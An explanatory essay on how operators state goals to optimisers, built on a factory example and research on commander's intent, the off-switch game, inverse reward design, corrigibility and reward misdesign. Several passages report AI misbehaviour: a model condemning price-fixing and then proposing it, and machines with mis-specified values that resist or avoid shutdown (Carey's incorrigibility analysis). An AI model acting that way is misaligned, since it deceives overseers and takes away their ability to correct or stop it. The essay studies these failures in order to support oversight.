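Each battalion commander received an order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then spent a week writing their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander.

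Next, all of them received two reports of unexpected developments. In one, something prevented the companies from carrying out their specific task, although they could still achieve the battalion commander's wider aim. In the other, the companies had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do, then saw the company commanders' answers and judged whether they matched those expectations.

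The 16 company commanders made 32 decisions. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them, or 53 per cent, as matching their intent. But in three of those 17, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the right answer by luck. In another three, the decision differed substantially from the one the battalion commander had described, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these six leaves 11 matching decisions, or 34 per cent.

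All of these officers had briefed back a plan before the test. Evidently a commander can hear a subordinate's whole plan and still not know what the subordinate will do if the plan fails. The study doesn't show how much the briefings helped, because no group went without them. It is also small enough that the true rate could easily be a fifth or a half. And it measured agreement, so a company commander who had a better idea than the battalion commander counted as a failure.

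The reasons for the mismatches are still useful. Company commanders who got it wrong generally didn't refer to the statement of intent. Some kept to their assigned task even when an event nearby threatened the purpose of the whole operation. Others wouldn't act without more information. Some disagreed with their battalion commander about what a standard term such as "delay" meant. The company commanders had served under their battalion commander for between a week and 21 months, and having worked together longer didn't seem to help.

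Shattuck also pointed out that subordinates need a statement of intent only when events depart from the plan, and by then the circumstances the commander had in mind have changed.

He proposed turning the study into a training exercise. The commander reasons aloud, on video, about what each subordinate should do in an unexpected situation. The subordinates then record their own reasoning without seeing the commander's, and a third officer helps everyone compare the recordings. The officer has to look at the reasons as well as the decisions, since two people can choose the same action for incompatible reasons.

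A factory could do this on paper. Before reading the optimiser's answer, the production manager would write down what should happen in some unexpected case, and the shift supervisor would compare the two. Involving someone else makes sense because battalion commanders wrongly accepted three answers themselves. People who hear roughly what they hoped for may stop checking, as the controller at Kuala Lumpur perhaps did.

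### What a machine has to state

A language model can paraphrase almost any instruction fluently, so a good paraphrase is weak evidence about what it will do. In Andon Labs' simulations, Claude Fable 5 condemned price-fixing and then proposed it. If asked, it would probably have restated a rule against price-fixing very well.

A plan is better evidence because the operator can compare it with what they expected and, later, with what happened. It should cover the actions the system will take, when it will stop, and the alternatives it rejected. The rejected alternatives are easy to leave out, but they show what the system gives up when two things the operator wants conflict.

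Military research supports asking about priorities. Holder describes a 2007 experiment by Winner and colleagues that compared intent statements prescribing particular courses of action with statements that gave priorities, such as how much weight to put on risk or cost, and left readers to infer the action. The statements with priorities led to closer agreement about what the commander wanted and helped people adapt. Holder suggests that explicit priorities could guide robots in the same way and let the human operator see what the robot is likely to do.

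Holder takes these lessons from other researchers' work on how people convey intent to each other, so applying them to robots is a proposal. It is sensible, but a machine may fail in ways that officers don't. An officer who has told the commander about a plan also risks their career and reputation if the unit does something else.

Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, separates what an operator wants done from how the operator wants it done. He found that research on machines that infer intent had concentrated on the first. He represents the second as a ranked set of quality goals and a list of constraints. For example, two production managers might both want 80,000 bottles a day, but one might put keeping the warehouse full ahead of limiting wear on the machines, while the other put limiting wear first.

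Schneider tested this with operators of simulated remotely piloted aircraft. He introduced disturbances meant to change their priorities during a trial, asked them to rank their goals, and tried to predict the rankings with software. By a rule-of-thumb standard, the predictions were accurate enough only to suggest that the approach could work. But his design allowed for people ranking their goals differently as the situation changes. A restatement that was right on the first day may therefore need repeating after a large customer leaves or a machine breaks down.

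He also criticises older assistants that infer what a user wants and act on it. These assistants keep their estimate of the user's intent in the program's internal structure, where users have trouble seeing it, let alone correcting it. A manager can at least read a written ranking and cross out what is wrong.

Having the goal said back only helps if the written plan is the one the optimiser will follow. If one program searches for the best production schedule and a language model writes a summary for the manager, the summary can be reassuring even if the schedule is terrible. It is safer to generate the statement from the schedule itself and have the production line's control software reject anything outside that statement. The supervisor can then compare the statement with the production log after the first day.

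### Two restatements of the factory's goal

Different ways of saying back the production manager's revised 30-day goal would expose different errors.

| What the manager asks for | An error it could expose |
|---|---|
| The words repeated | The optimiser has recorded a stock limit of 16,000 instead of 160,000. |
| The purpose restated | It treats the reserve as a way to keep the machines busy, when the company wants it as protection against shortages. |
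| The plan | It will postpone maintenance until the last week. |
| A decision in a case the goal didn't foresee | It will leave the line stopped because a customer has returned faulty bottles. |

A weak restatement might read:

> The goal is to make enough sound bottles over the next 30 days to fill confirmed orders, while holding no more than 160,000 in stock and keeping every planned maintenance stop.

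Having the goal said back would expose a wrong number or a missing condition, and the manager can check it in seconds. But it only confirms that the optimiser has the wording right.

Now suppose the optimiser starts with an empty warehouse and sets out its plan:

> The line will run at 100,000 bottles a day from tomorrow. If customers buy 80,000 a day, stock will reach 160,000 on day 8, and the line will stop until sales reduce it. Every bottle that leaves the mould in one piece will count as sound, before the pressure test. All four maintenance stops will be in the last week, so that the reserve fills sooner. The plan does not use a rate of 90,000 a day, which would reduce wear on the machines, because the reserve would then take 16 days to fill. On day 30 the line will stop unless the production manager renews the goal.

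This plan is consistent with every sentence in the weak restatement. It keeps all four maintenance stops, as the manager asked, but the machines would run for three weeks without one. The manager presumably meant the stops to stay on their planned dates and saw no need to say so.

The pressure test involves a disagreement about the word "sound", much like the officers' disagreement about "delay". If some bottles crack under pressure, the warehouse will contain fewer usable bottles than the counter shows. The weak restatement uses the word "sound" without indicating that this could happen.

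The rejected option of 90,000 bottles a day shows the ranking that Schneider's method is meant to capture. The optimiser puts a full reserve ahead of limiting wear on the machines. Nobody specified which mattered more, so its choice may be wrong, but the manager can now decide. If two readings of the goal would lead to very different plans, the optimiser could also ask before choosing one.

Even this plan covers only a month that goes as expected. Suppose a customer returns 200,000 faulty bottles and a forklift driver puts them in the warehouse. The stock counter now reads at least 200,000, so the goal requires the line to stop. Nobody will buy the faulty bottles, so the reading can't fall below 160,000 until someone takes them away. Once the good stock runs out, customers will wait for bottles while the line stands idle.

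This resembles the first report in Shattuck's study, because the literal task conflicts with its purpose. The company set the limit to avoid a surplus of bottles, and would want returned bottles left out of the count. The optimiser has no permission to alter the stock counter, so it should stop and immediately tell the manager what is wrong. If it only repeated the 160,000 limit, that would show it had understood the rule but not the reason for it.

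### A goal can be understood and still be unwise

Even if the manager corrects the maintenance dates, the meaning of "sound" and the ranking, and the optimiser then restates everything as the manager meant it, the reserve of 160,000 bottles may still be too small. If the line stands idle for a week, customers will order 560,000 bottles and the company will be 400,000 short. That shortfall would not come from a misunderstanding, since the manager chose the size of the reserve.

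A restatement can also repeat a mistake about the facts. If the optimiser relies on a manager who wrongly believes that every bottle sells, its plan will forecast no surplus. An independent sales figure would reveal the mistake, but rewording the restatement would not.

For the original instruction to maximise output, a complete plan would have to state that the line will make 100,000 bottles a day with no stopping point, and that the optimiser rejected 80,000 because it means fewer bottles. A manager who had never thought about unsold stock might well notice the problem on reading this. But a manager who wants to please head office could understand the plan completely and still approve it.

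## When the machine should ask and when it should wait

The optimiser in the last example put a full reserve ahead of sparing the machines, although nobody had told it which mattered more. It could have asked the production manager first. But a schedule involves dozens of choices like this, and settling every one would be about as much work for the manager as writing the schedule. The owner needs a way to tell which questions are worth interrupting the manager for.

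### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a very simple version of this problem in *The Off-Switch Game*. They started from the argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers, had summed this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". They wanted to know what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone.

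The game has two players, a person and a robot, which can stand for any automated system. The robot is considering an action worth some amount U to the person, and U may be negative. The person knows U, while the robot has only beliefs about it. The robot aims only to get the person as much value as it can.

The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it proposes and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off, which has a payoff of zero.

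| Robot's move | Result if the person would allow the action | Result if the person would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones. Waiting is then never worse for the robot than the other two moves, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

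The gain from waiting, compared with the best the robot could do alone, is the smaller of two amounts:

> gain = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

A robot that always switched itself off would miss some benefit on average, and one that always acted would do some harm on average. Without help, a sensible robot chooses the option for which this missed benefit or harm is smaller, and the person's decision saves it that smaller loss.

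The benefit of waiting depends on the person's decision carrying information about U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would sometimes yield U and sometimes zero. The robot would do at least as well by acting if it expected U to be above zero and switching itself off otherwise.

### What a question is worth in the factory

Suppose the production manager has typed only "maximise output", and the optimiser assigns a probability of 0.3 to the owner wanting extra stock, perhaps for a large new customer. If the owner does, running at full output for 180 days is worth EUR 50,000. If not, it loses the EUR 360,000 worked out earlier. Producing to order is worth zero, so it corresponds to switching off in the game.

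If the optimiser simply acts on the words, the expected result is a heavy loss:

> 0.3 × 50,000 − 0.7 × 360,000 = −EUR 237,000

Producing to order avoids that loss. Asking someone who always knows the answer is better still, because the factory then makes extra bottles only when the owner wants them. That is worth 0.3 × 50,000, or EUR 15,000, before subtracting the cost of asking.

Real questions take up people's time, and real answers can be wrong. If a question costs EUR 500 and the answer is right with probability r, asking is worth:

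> 15,000r − 252,000(1 − r) − 500

The 252,000 is the loss of EUR 360,000 multiplied by the 0.7 chance that the owner doesn't want the stock.

| Chance that the answer is right | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| 100% | EUR 14,500 |
| 99% | EUR 11,830 |
| 95% | EUR 1,150 |
| About 94.6% | EUR 0 |
| 90% | −EUR 12,200 |

The factory would do better to produce to order than to act on the answer of a manager who is right nine times out of ten, even though such a manager sounds reliable.

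The formula assumes that the manager is equally likely to make either mistake, but wrongly refusing extra stock forgoes EUR 50,000, while wrongly approving it loses EUR 360,000. People who approve requests by reflex make the more costly mistake. If the manager never approved unwanted stock but refused wanted stock three times in ten, asking would still be worth EUR 10,000. If the manager's only mistake were approving unwanted stock, asking would stop being worthwhile once wrong approvals reached about 6 per cent.

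Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a less harmful pattern of error, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, the chance that the person allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at EUR 50,000, the manager would approve wanted stock about 73 per cent of the time and the ruinous surplus less than once in a thousand times. Asking would be worth about EUR 10,300 after its cost, even though only 92 per cent of the answers would be right. This pattern may describe a manager who has just seen the sales figures, but it fits poorly if the manager hasn't noticed that much is at stake.

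### Why a certain machine has no reason to ask

The value of a question also depends on how sure the optimiser already is. Here the answer is always right, and the EUR 500 cost has not been subtracted from the gain.

| Chance that the owner wants extra stock | Best result without asking | Result with a perfect answer | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | EUR 0 | EUR 15,000 | EUR 15,000 |
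| 0.9 | EUR 9,000 | EUR 45,000 | EUR 36,000 |
| 0.99 | EUR 45,900 | EUR 49,500 | EUR 3,600 |
| 1 | EUR 50,000 | EUR 50,000 | EUR 0 |

The gain peaks at about EUR 43,900, when the chance is roughly 0.88 and full output and producing to order have equal expected value for the optimiser. It falls quickly as the chance rises further. At 0.999, a perfect answer is worth EUR 360, less than the cost of asking.

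When a machine is completely certain of its goal, consulting even a perfect judge adds nothing, and deferring to a judge who sometimes errs makes things worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a terrible judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But a machine that is certain and wrong would also deny a competent adult an off switch.

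When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, one formula combines its uncertainty with the person's reliability:

> gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and σ² is the variance, which measures how unsure the robot is. The term π′(U) measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises. P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore benefits from waiting when it is unsure and the person's permission closely follows the action's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

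In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, more doubt strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but the robot produced the most value when its doubt matched the evidence. Excess doubt did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from. In the factory, 30 questions at EUR 500 each would use up the whole EUR 15,000 that a perfect answer is worth.

Later researchers have added some of what this simple game omits. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a person with limited rationality who sends the machine messages about their preferences, and examine how the cost of a message changes the best strategy. They again find that the machine has no reason to leave the switch alone unless it is uncertain about what the person values. *The Oversight Game* (2025) covers a series of decisions, and at each one the AI chooses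 either to act ("play") or to "ask". The AI's reason to accept oversight comes from the rewards it learns, so it doesn't need built-in doubt about the person's wishes.

Another limit of the original game is that the person is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might gain by disabling the switch, consulting it and then deciding for itself.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

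The factory calculation began with a 0.3 chance that the owner wants extra stock. An optimiser that treats "maximise output" as a complete statement of what the owner wants would set that chance to 1 and never ask the owner.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a machine should treat its stated goal as evidence about what the designer wants. Designers write a goal with particular situations in mind and usually pick one that works well there. The machine can therefore work backwards and ask which true goals would have made the designer's choice a sensible one in those situations. In their model:

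> P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well the resulting behaviour would serve the true goal in the situations the designer had in mind. A larger β means a more skilful designer. The machine then uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how likely each possible goal is to be the true one.

If head office wrote "maximise output" when every bottle sold, the instruction was equally suited to an owner who wanted as many bottles as possible and one who wanted only as many as customers would buy. It is therefore no evidence of which kind of owner the optimiser works for, and reading it should not change the probability the optimiser assigns to each.

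The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the reward favoured short routes that avoided grass. The test map also contained 5 per cent lava, which the designer hadn't thought of. A robot that followed the reward as written drove through the lava when that was quicker. A robot that used inverse reward design took into account that the designer's map gave no information about lava, and went round it.

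In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. It still avoided lava more often than the literal robot. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The sorting made it harder for the other robot to work out which true goals were plausible.

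A robot that is unsure of its goal isn't necessarily cautious. If it maximises the average over all plausible goals, it behaves just as if it were certain of the average goal. The researchers therefore had it choose the route that did best under the worst plausible goal. If the factory's optimiser put the chance that the owner wants extra stock at 0.9, planning for the average would mean full output, worth EUR 9,000, while planning for the worst would mean producing to order, worth nothing. Asking a perfect judge would bring in EUR 44,500 after the cost of asking.

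Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst will also avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. They expect that it will be essential for the robot to ask the designer follow-up questions. Their method also assumes that designers make random mistakes, but a head office may make the same mistake in every instruction it writes. The method also requires that the goals the machine considers include the true one, or something close to it.

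### When the machine should simply obey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) is mainly about that last assumption. In its model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. The robot treats each order as evidence of what the person wants, then decides whether to follow it.

If a robot's model of a person is correct, acting on what it infers the person wants is at least as good as obeying every order, and better when the person makes mistakes. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the orders it gets, so owners who insist on obedience give up some value.

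The result changes when the robot's model omits something the person cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated choices among ten actions, with ten features that mattered to the person. A robot whose model left out some of those features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. When the model instead included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it needed to but still did better in the end than one that always obeyed.

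Suppose the factory optimiser's model includes sales and stock but not machine wear, and the manager orders it to slow the line because a bearing is failing. No combination of sales and stock explains the order, so the optimiser treats it as a mistake and doesn't slow the line. If the model also included wear, energy use and a dozen other things the manager might care about, the optimiser could find some explanation for the order and follow it.

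Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether its model of the operator's preferences can explain them. In their simulation, the trial lasted ten orders. If too many orders look irrational, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This worked in the simulation, where the missing features affected the orders from the start. In a factory, a problem such as a worn bearing might not affect the orders until after the first ten, so the trial would miss it.

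Their advice is to build machines that eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, and that err on the side of obedience until then. That is sensible, but an obedient optimiser would also have obeyed the order to "maximise output". Obedience is most useful for orders to stop or slow down, because disobeying one can turn a bad plan into a large loss.

### Errors the machine cannot doubt

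Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire them. In the off-switch game, machines seem to be corrigible without any special rule, as long as they are unsure what people want.

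Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this works only if the machine is unsure about the right things. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader theory behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goal by working with them. In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the machine values the bad outcome at +54.

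A machine with the error always takes the risky action, whatever the person says, because it calculates an expected payoff of at least 2 either way. The error coincides with the bad outcome 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even if the machine earned the maximum of 2 in every other case, the person would be better off without it. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates no benefit from following it.

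The same thing would happen in the factory if somebody entered the cost of unsold bottles as income. The optimiser would then calculate that full output would earn either EUR 50,000 or EUR 360,000. The owner's goal would still be uncertain, but the optimiser's calculations would show no possible loss for the manager to prevent. Asking would therefore gain nothing and still cost EUR 500.

Carey proposes hard-coding the machine to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. In his example this restores a positive average of 0.9, because the person can ask for the safe action and shut down any machine that ignores the request. But if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the command works, it will. Rewarding the machine for shutting down can make it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Carey also tries giving it exactly the reward it expected from carrying on. The machine then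 avoids the shutdown button if doing so brings even a small gain in reward, but not if it brings a small loss.

Defenders of the off-switch game can reply that its theorem was never meant to cover a machine with false beliefs, and that designers could make the machine doubt the sign of its costs too. The original researchers had listed errors in the model as future work. Carey answers that a machine can't reason about every possible goal and world, so designers will use shortcuts that contain errors, and people want an off switch for exactly the occasions when everything else has failed.

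Carey's argument is stronger. Uncertainty gives a machine a good reason to ask, but the ability to stop it shouldn't depend on its reasoning. In the factory, a separate controller could halt the line at 160,000 bottles in stock. Carey's warning about avoiding the button would still apply if the optimiser could divert bottles to a warehouse the controller doesn't count. That is one reason to let the optimiser change only the line speed and the schedule.

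Correction can also fail without a programming error. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building a shape together from blocks. The robot knows that the person wants one of two shapes. At one point, the person's shape needs a block at the side, while the other shape could take its next block at the side or on top.

The person puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that people place blocks as if they were building alone, so it calculates that someone who wanted the other shape would have made the same move half the time. If it gave the person's shape a probability of b before the move, it now gives it 2b/(1 + b). A probability of 0.3 rises only to 0.46, so the robot still favours the other shape and completes it with its next block. Putting a block on top would not have helped, because that is also part of the wrong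 shape. Whenever b is below one third, no move by the person can prevent the mistake.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves partly to send a message. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top to make that clear, so when the person puts it at the side, the robot can infer which shape they want. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in a class of tasks where the goals can be matched to distinct actions.

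Critics of such methods point out that people may not be trying to teach the robot anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the method still makes the robot more responsive to the person. An owner could apply the idea without the mathematics by having the optimiser give a manager's correction more weight than routine orders, since people usually correct a machine because they want it to act differently.

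### How well current agents ask

An agent that asks questions has to notice that information is missing and then decide who or what can supply it. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer who wants to move to a later flight. Only the customer knows what "later" means, but the airline's records contain the ticket number. The researchers analysed 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, and found that 89.1 per cent of the missing information concerned the world and 10.9 per cent concerned the user.

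The PROUR method has a language model propose several interpretations of the user's goal and estimate what the agent should do next under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the agent asks the user. If the interpretations agree but the right action is still unclear, the agent checks the records. Otherwise it acts.

If one reading of the factory's goal means making 100,000 bottles a day and another means 80,000, the optimiser should ask the manager which is intended. If every reading means "fill the orders" but it is unclear whether orders stand at 80,000 or 60,000, the optimiser should check the order book. PROUR settles questions about the goal first, because the goal determines which facts are worth checking.

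On τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, agents using PROUR succeeded 28.17 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues report an improvement of 4.57 per cent over the best earlier method, with 2.17 fewer steps per task. Because the agent ran on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and a language model played the customer, the comparison between methods is more useful than the success rate. That rate is poor, so agents evidently still fail in many other ways when they direct questions to the right place.

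*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) is about goals that users leave unsaid. In its opening example, a person asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

Researchers built 500 planning puzzles in five domains and withheld some of a person's goals from the models. The models saw the plan the person had in mind, which contained hints about the missing goals. When asked to name all the person's goals, none of the models asked a question first. But the prompt requested an immediate answer, which weakens this as evidence that models don't ask for clarification.

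In a second experiment, they told the models to ask questions and had another language model answer as the person. The results, for one of the two wordings they tried, were mixed:

| Model and domain | All goals correct without questions | All goals correct after questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Blocksworld | 13% | 42% |
| Gemma, Satellite | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen, Blocksworld | 19% | 27% |
| Qwen, Driverlog | 39% | 31% |
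| Qwen, Rovers | 52% | 37% |

After the models asked questions, the share of their answers that included goals the person didn't have also rose, from 17 to 33 per cent for Gemma and from 11 to 36 per cent for Qwen. This may be partly because the simulated person sometimes gave false or confused answers, though at other times it listed the hidden goals. Both models are fairly small, so the strongest current systems might do better. But the drop in some domains fits the factory calculation, where an unreliable answer can be worse than none.

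Sometimes an agent has to work out the goal over a whole conversation. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, built a system called GOOD that keeps a written list of possible goals. After each reply, the system uses a language model to simulate a person with each goal and measures how likely that person would be to give that reply. It then updates the probability of every goal. If the reply is most likely to come from a person with no particular goal, the system adds new goals to the list.

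Ma and colleagues tested GOOD as a grocery shopper for ten simulated customers and as a household robot for five. They compared it with two other versions. One kept a list of possible goals but just asked a language model which was most likely. The other kept no list and acted directly on the conversation. Human raters clearly preferred GOOD's results to the first version's, but saw no significant improvement over the second's. The list is still useful because a manager can read it and remove a goal, and because it provides the kind of probability that the factory calculation needs.

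Vijayvargiya and colleagues built *Ambig-SWE*, a more practical test from software engineering, by removing details from real requests to fix bugs. They compared agents that had the full request, agents that had only the vague version, and agents that had the vague version but could question a simulated user. The models had trouble telling vague requests from complete ones, but when they asked, the answers helped them fix considerably more bugs. An owner could therefore tell an agent when to ask, instead of relying on it to notice that something is missing.

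### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies give their models written rules about unclear requests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, take an approach similar to the factory calculation. It says a model should keep down the total burden on the user from wrong assumptions, unnecessary questions and delay. If a request is ambiguous, the model should often make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask where that would help. An agent working alone should usually check with the user before a high-stakes step if it is seriously unsure.

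Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. Because stopping during a long task can waste a lot of time, it says Claude should look for ways to ask while it carries on working, or make choices that people can see and reverse. Claude should take particular care before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

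Both companies leave the model to judge how unsure it is and how much is at stake, which gives it a lot of discretion. In Willison's scroll bar example, Claude Fable 5 took several steps without asking, but none were destructive and it arguably stayed within the rules. An owner who wants to be told about such steps in advance has to say so.

### Asking without stopping the factory

The optimiser should ask about extra stock before it speeds up the line. It can produce to order while it waits, so a three-day delay in the manager's reply costs the factory little. Running at full output for those three days could cost EUR 6,000.

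A good question would also give the manager the facts needed to answer it:

> Customers are ordering 80,000 bottles a day, and the line can make 100,000. At full capacity, it would make 3.6 million extra bottles over 180 days, which will cost EUR 360,000 if nobody buys them. Does the company want extra stock and, if so, how much and for which customer? Until you reply, the line will make 80,000 bottles a day.

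Asking which customer the stock is for makes it harder for the manager to say yes without thinking. It also gives the manager a reason to check with the sales office, which is more likely to know.

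## Testing the goal on cases and consequences

By now the production manager has put limits on the goal, seen the optimiser's plan and answered its question about extra stock. People are poor at doing a last check by rereading the whole goal, even when it is short and exact. They do better when they can compare the outcomes the goal rewards with the outcomes they want.

### Checking a goal by reading it

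Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to check rules for a simulated game of capture the flag. Some were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods, which uses mathematical logic to describe and check systems. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with starting positions on a grid and a specification, a set of rules that the blue team's plan had to satisfy. For each case, participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the rules would win, no plan could satisfy them, or some plan could satisfy them and still lose.

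On average they were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would be expected to give the right answer 50 per cent of the time.

The researchers wrote the rules in signal temporal logic (the STL of the title), a notation for stating what must be true and when. Participants saw the rules as raw formulas, indented English or decision trees. They liked the English best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Knowing formal methods helped a little. The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

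Participants erred mostly towards approval. They usually recognised a valid specification, but usually failed to notice when the rules allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The production manager may have done the same with "keep every planned maintenance stop", the rule that let the optimiser move all four stops to the last week.

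All the participants were new to this task, and a wrong answer cost them only a small bonus, so professionals with more at stake might do better. But little evidence supports the belief that such rules are easy to check. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable, and none had tested that claim on anyone except its own authors. They suggest showing people examples of what a specification allows, or having them choose between several specifications.

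### Sanity checks on a scoring rule

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as many points as possible, and a formula called the reward function awards them. Most people cannot say how many points a good outcome deserves, but they can often say which of two outcomes is worse. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses such comparisons to test reward functions. It presents eight checks, which also work for goals that people write for other optimisers.

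| Problem to look for | How it could appear in the factory's goal |
|---|---|
| Points for a method instead of a result | The optimiser earns points for running the line fast. |
| A ranking that people would reverse | A month with 600,000 unsold bottles scores higher than a month with none. |
| Too much tolerance of risk | A small saving outweighs a high chance of wrecking a machine. |
| A loophole | A bonus for clearing the warehouse encourages the optimiser to fill it first. |
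| Something missing | Machine wear costs nothing. |
| Something counted twice | The goal charges for unsold bottles and again for storing them. |
| Tuning by trial and error | The manager changes the prices until last month's schedule looks right. |
| An incomplete description | Nobody has written down when the run ends. |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the goal has a fault. The other four are warnings that it may have one.

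Knox and colleagues applied the checks to published research on self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They had enough information to calculate both scores for nine reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score.

The remaining two failed a stricter test, which adds chance to the comparison. Suppose a successful drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 50. Driving then scores the same as staying parked when the chance of success, p, satisfies:

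> 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

The answer is p = 5/6, so this reward function favours driving whenever the risk of a crash is below one in six. Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for the nine published functions and converted the results into kilometres per crash. Even the strictest would favour driving at a crash rate about 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from research on a racing game, where crashes matter less.

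Designers have a reason to set a low penalty for crashes, because a car that loses many points for each one may learn early in training that the safest thing is never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a car that already drives fairly well, or begin training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value. Either way, the goal that people approve can include the true penalty.

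These checks depend on someone thinking of the right comparison. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive way to validate reward functions for driving. It described driving as too complicated a domain for checking by hand whether a function encourages bad behaviour to be practical.

### Turning the comparison into a number

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well a goal's ranking matches a person's. A person ranks a set of outcomes, the reward function ranks the same outcomes by score, and the researchers count the pairs on which the two agree (P) and disagree (Q):

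> coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1, when the two rankings are exact opposites, to 1, when they are the same.

In a test of the coefficient, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning repeatedly chose between two reward functions for an agent that had to find food and water in a small grid. They could always see how an expert had ranked 12 examples of the agent's behaviour. When they saw only this ranking and the two functions, they chose the function that trained the better agent 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they also saw the coefficient for each function, they chose correctly 93 per cent of the time.

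That comparison slightly favors the coefficient, because the "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success and so contained no human mistakes. The study also didn't count the time a real expert would have spent ranking.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the coefficient on a harder task in a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners set eight weights in a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and 20 per cent when the practitioner had seen only the scores of individual flights. With six people in one group and five in the other, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The work was still slow, since practitioners with the coefficient adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared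 with 50 for the others.

A single coefficient can also obscure how serious a disagreement is. In an example from the 2025 paper, four driving outcomes give six pairs. The reward function orders five of them correctly, for a coefficient of 0.67, which may sound acceptable. But the pair it gets wrong is a car that stays parked and a car that crashes one time in ten. The person checking should therefore look at which pairs are misordered as well as the coefficient.

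### Four months at the factory

The limits written into the factory's goal rule out any overtime. Suppose the manager now wants the optimiser to use overtime when it is worth the money, and drafts a goal based on cost:

> Fill every order at the lowest cost, counting EUR 0.10 for each unsold bottle and EUR 30 for each hour of overtime.

This goal reads well and would prevent the original surplus. To test it, the manager describes four ways a 30-day month could turn out and asks the owner to rank them without seeing the costs. Customers buy 2.4 million bottles in each. The manager describes machine wear by how many of the four maintenance stops were missed.

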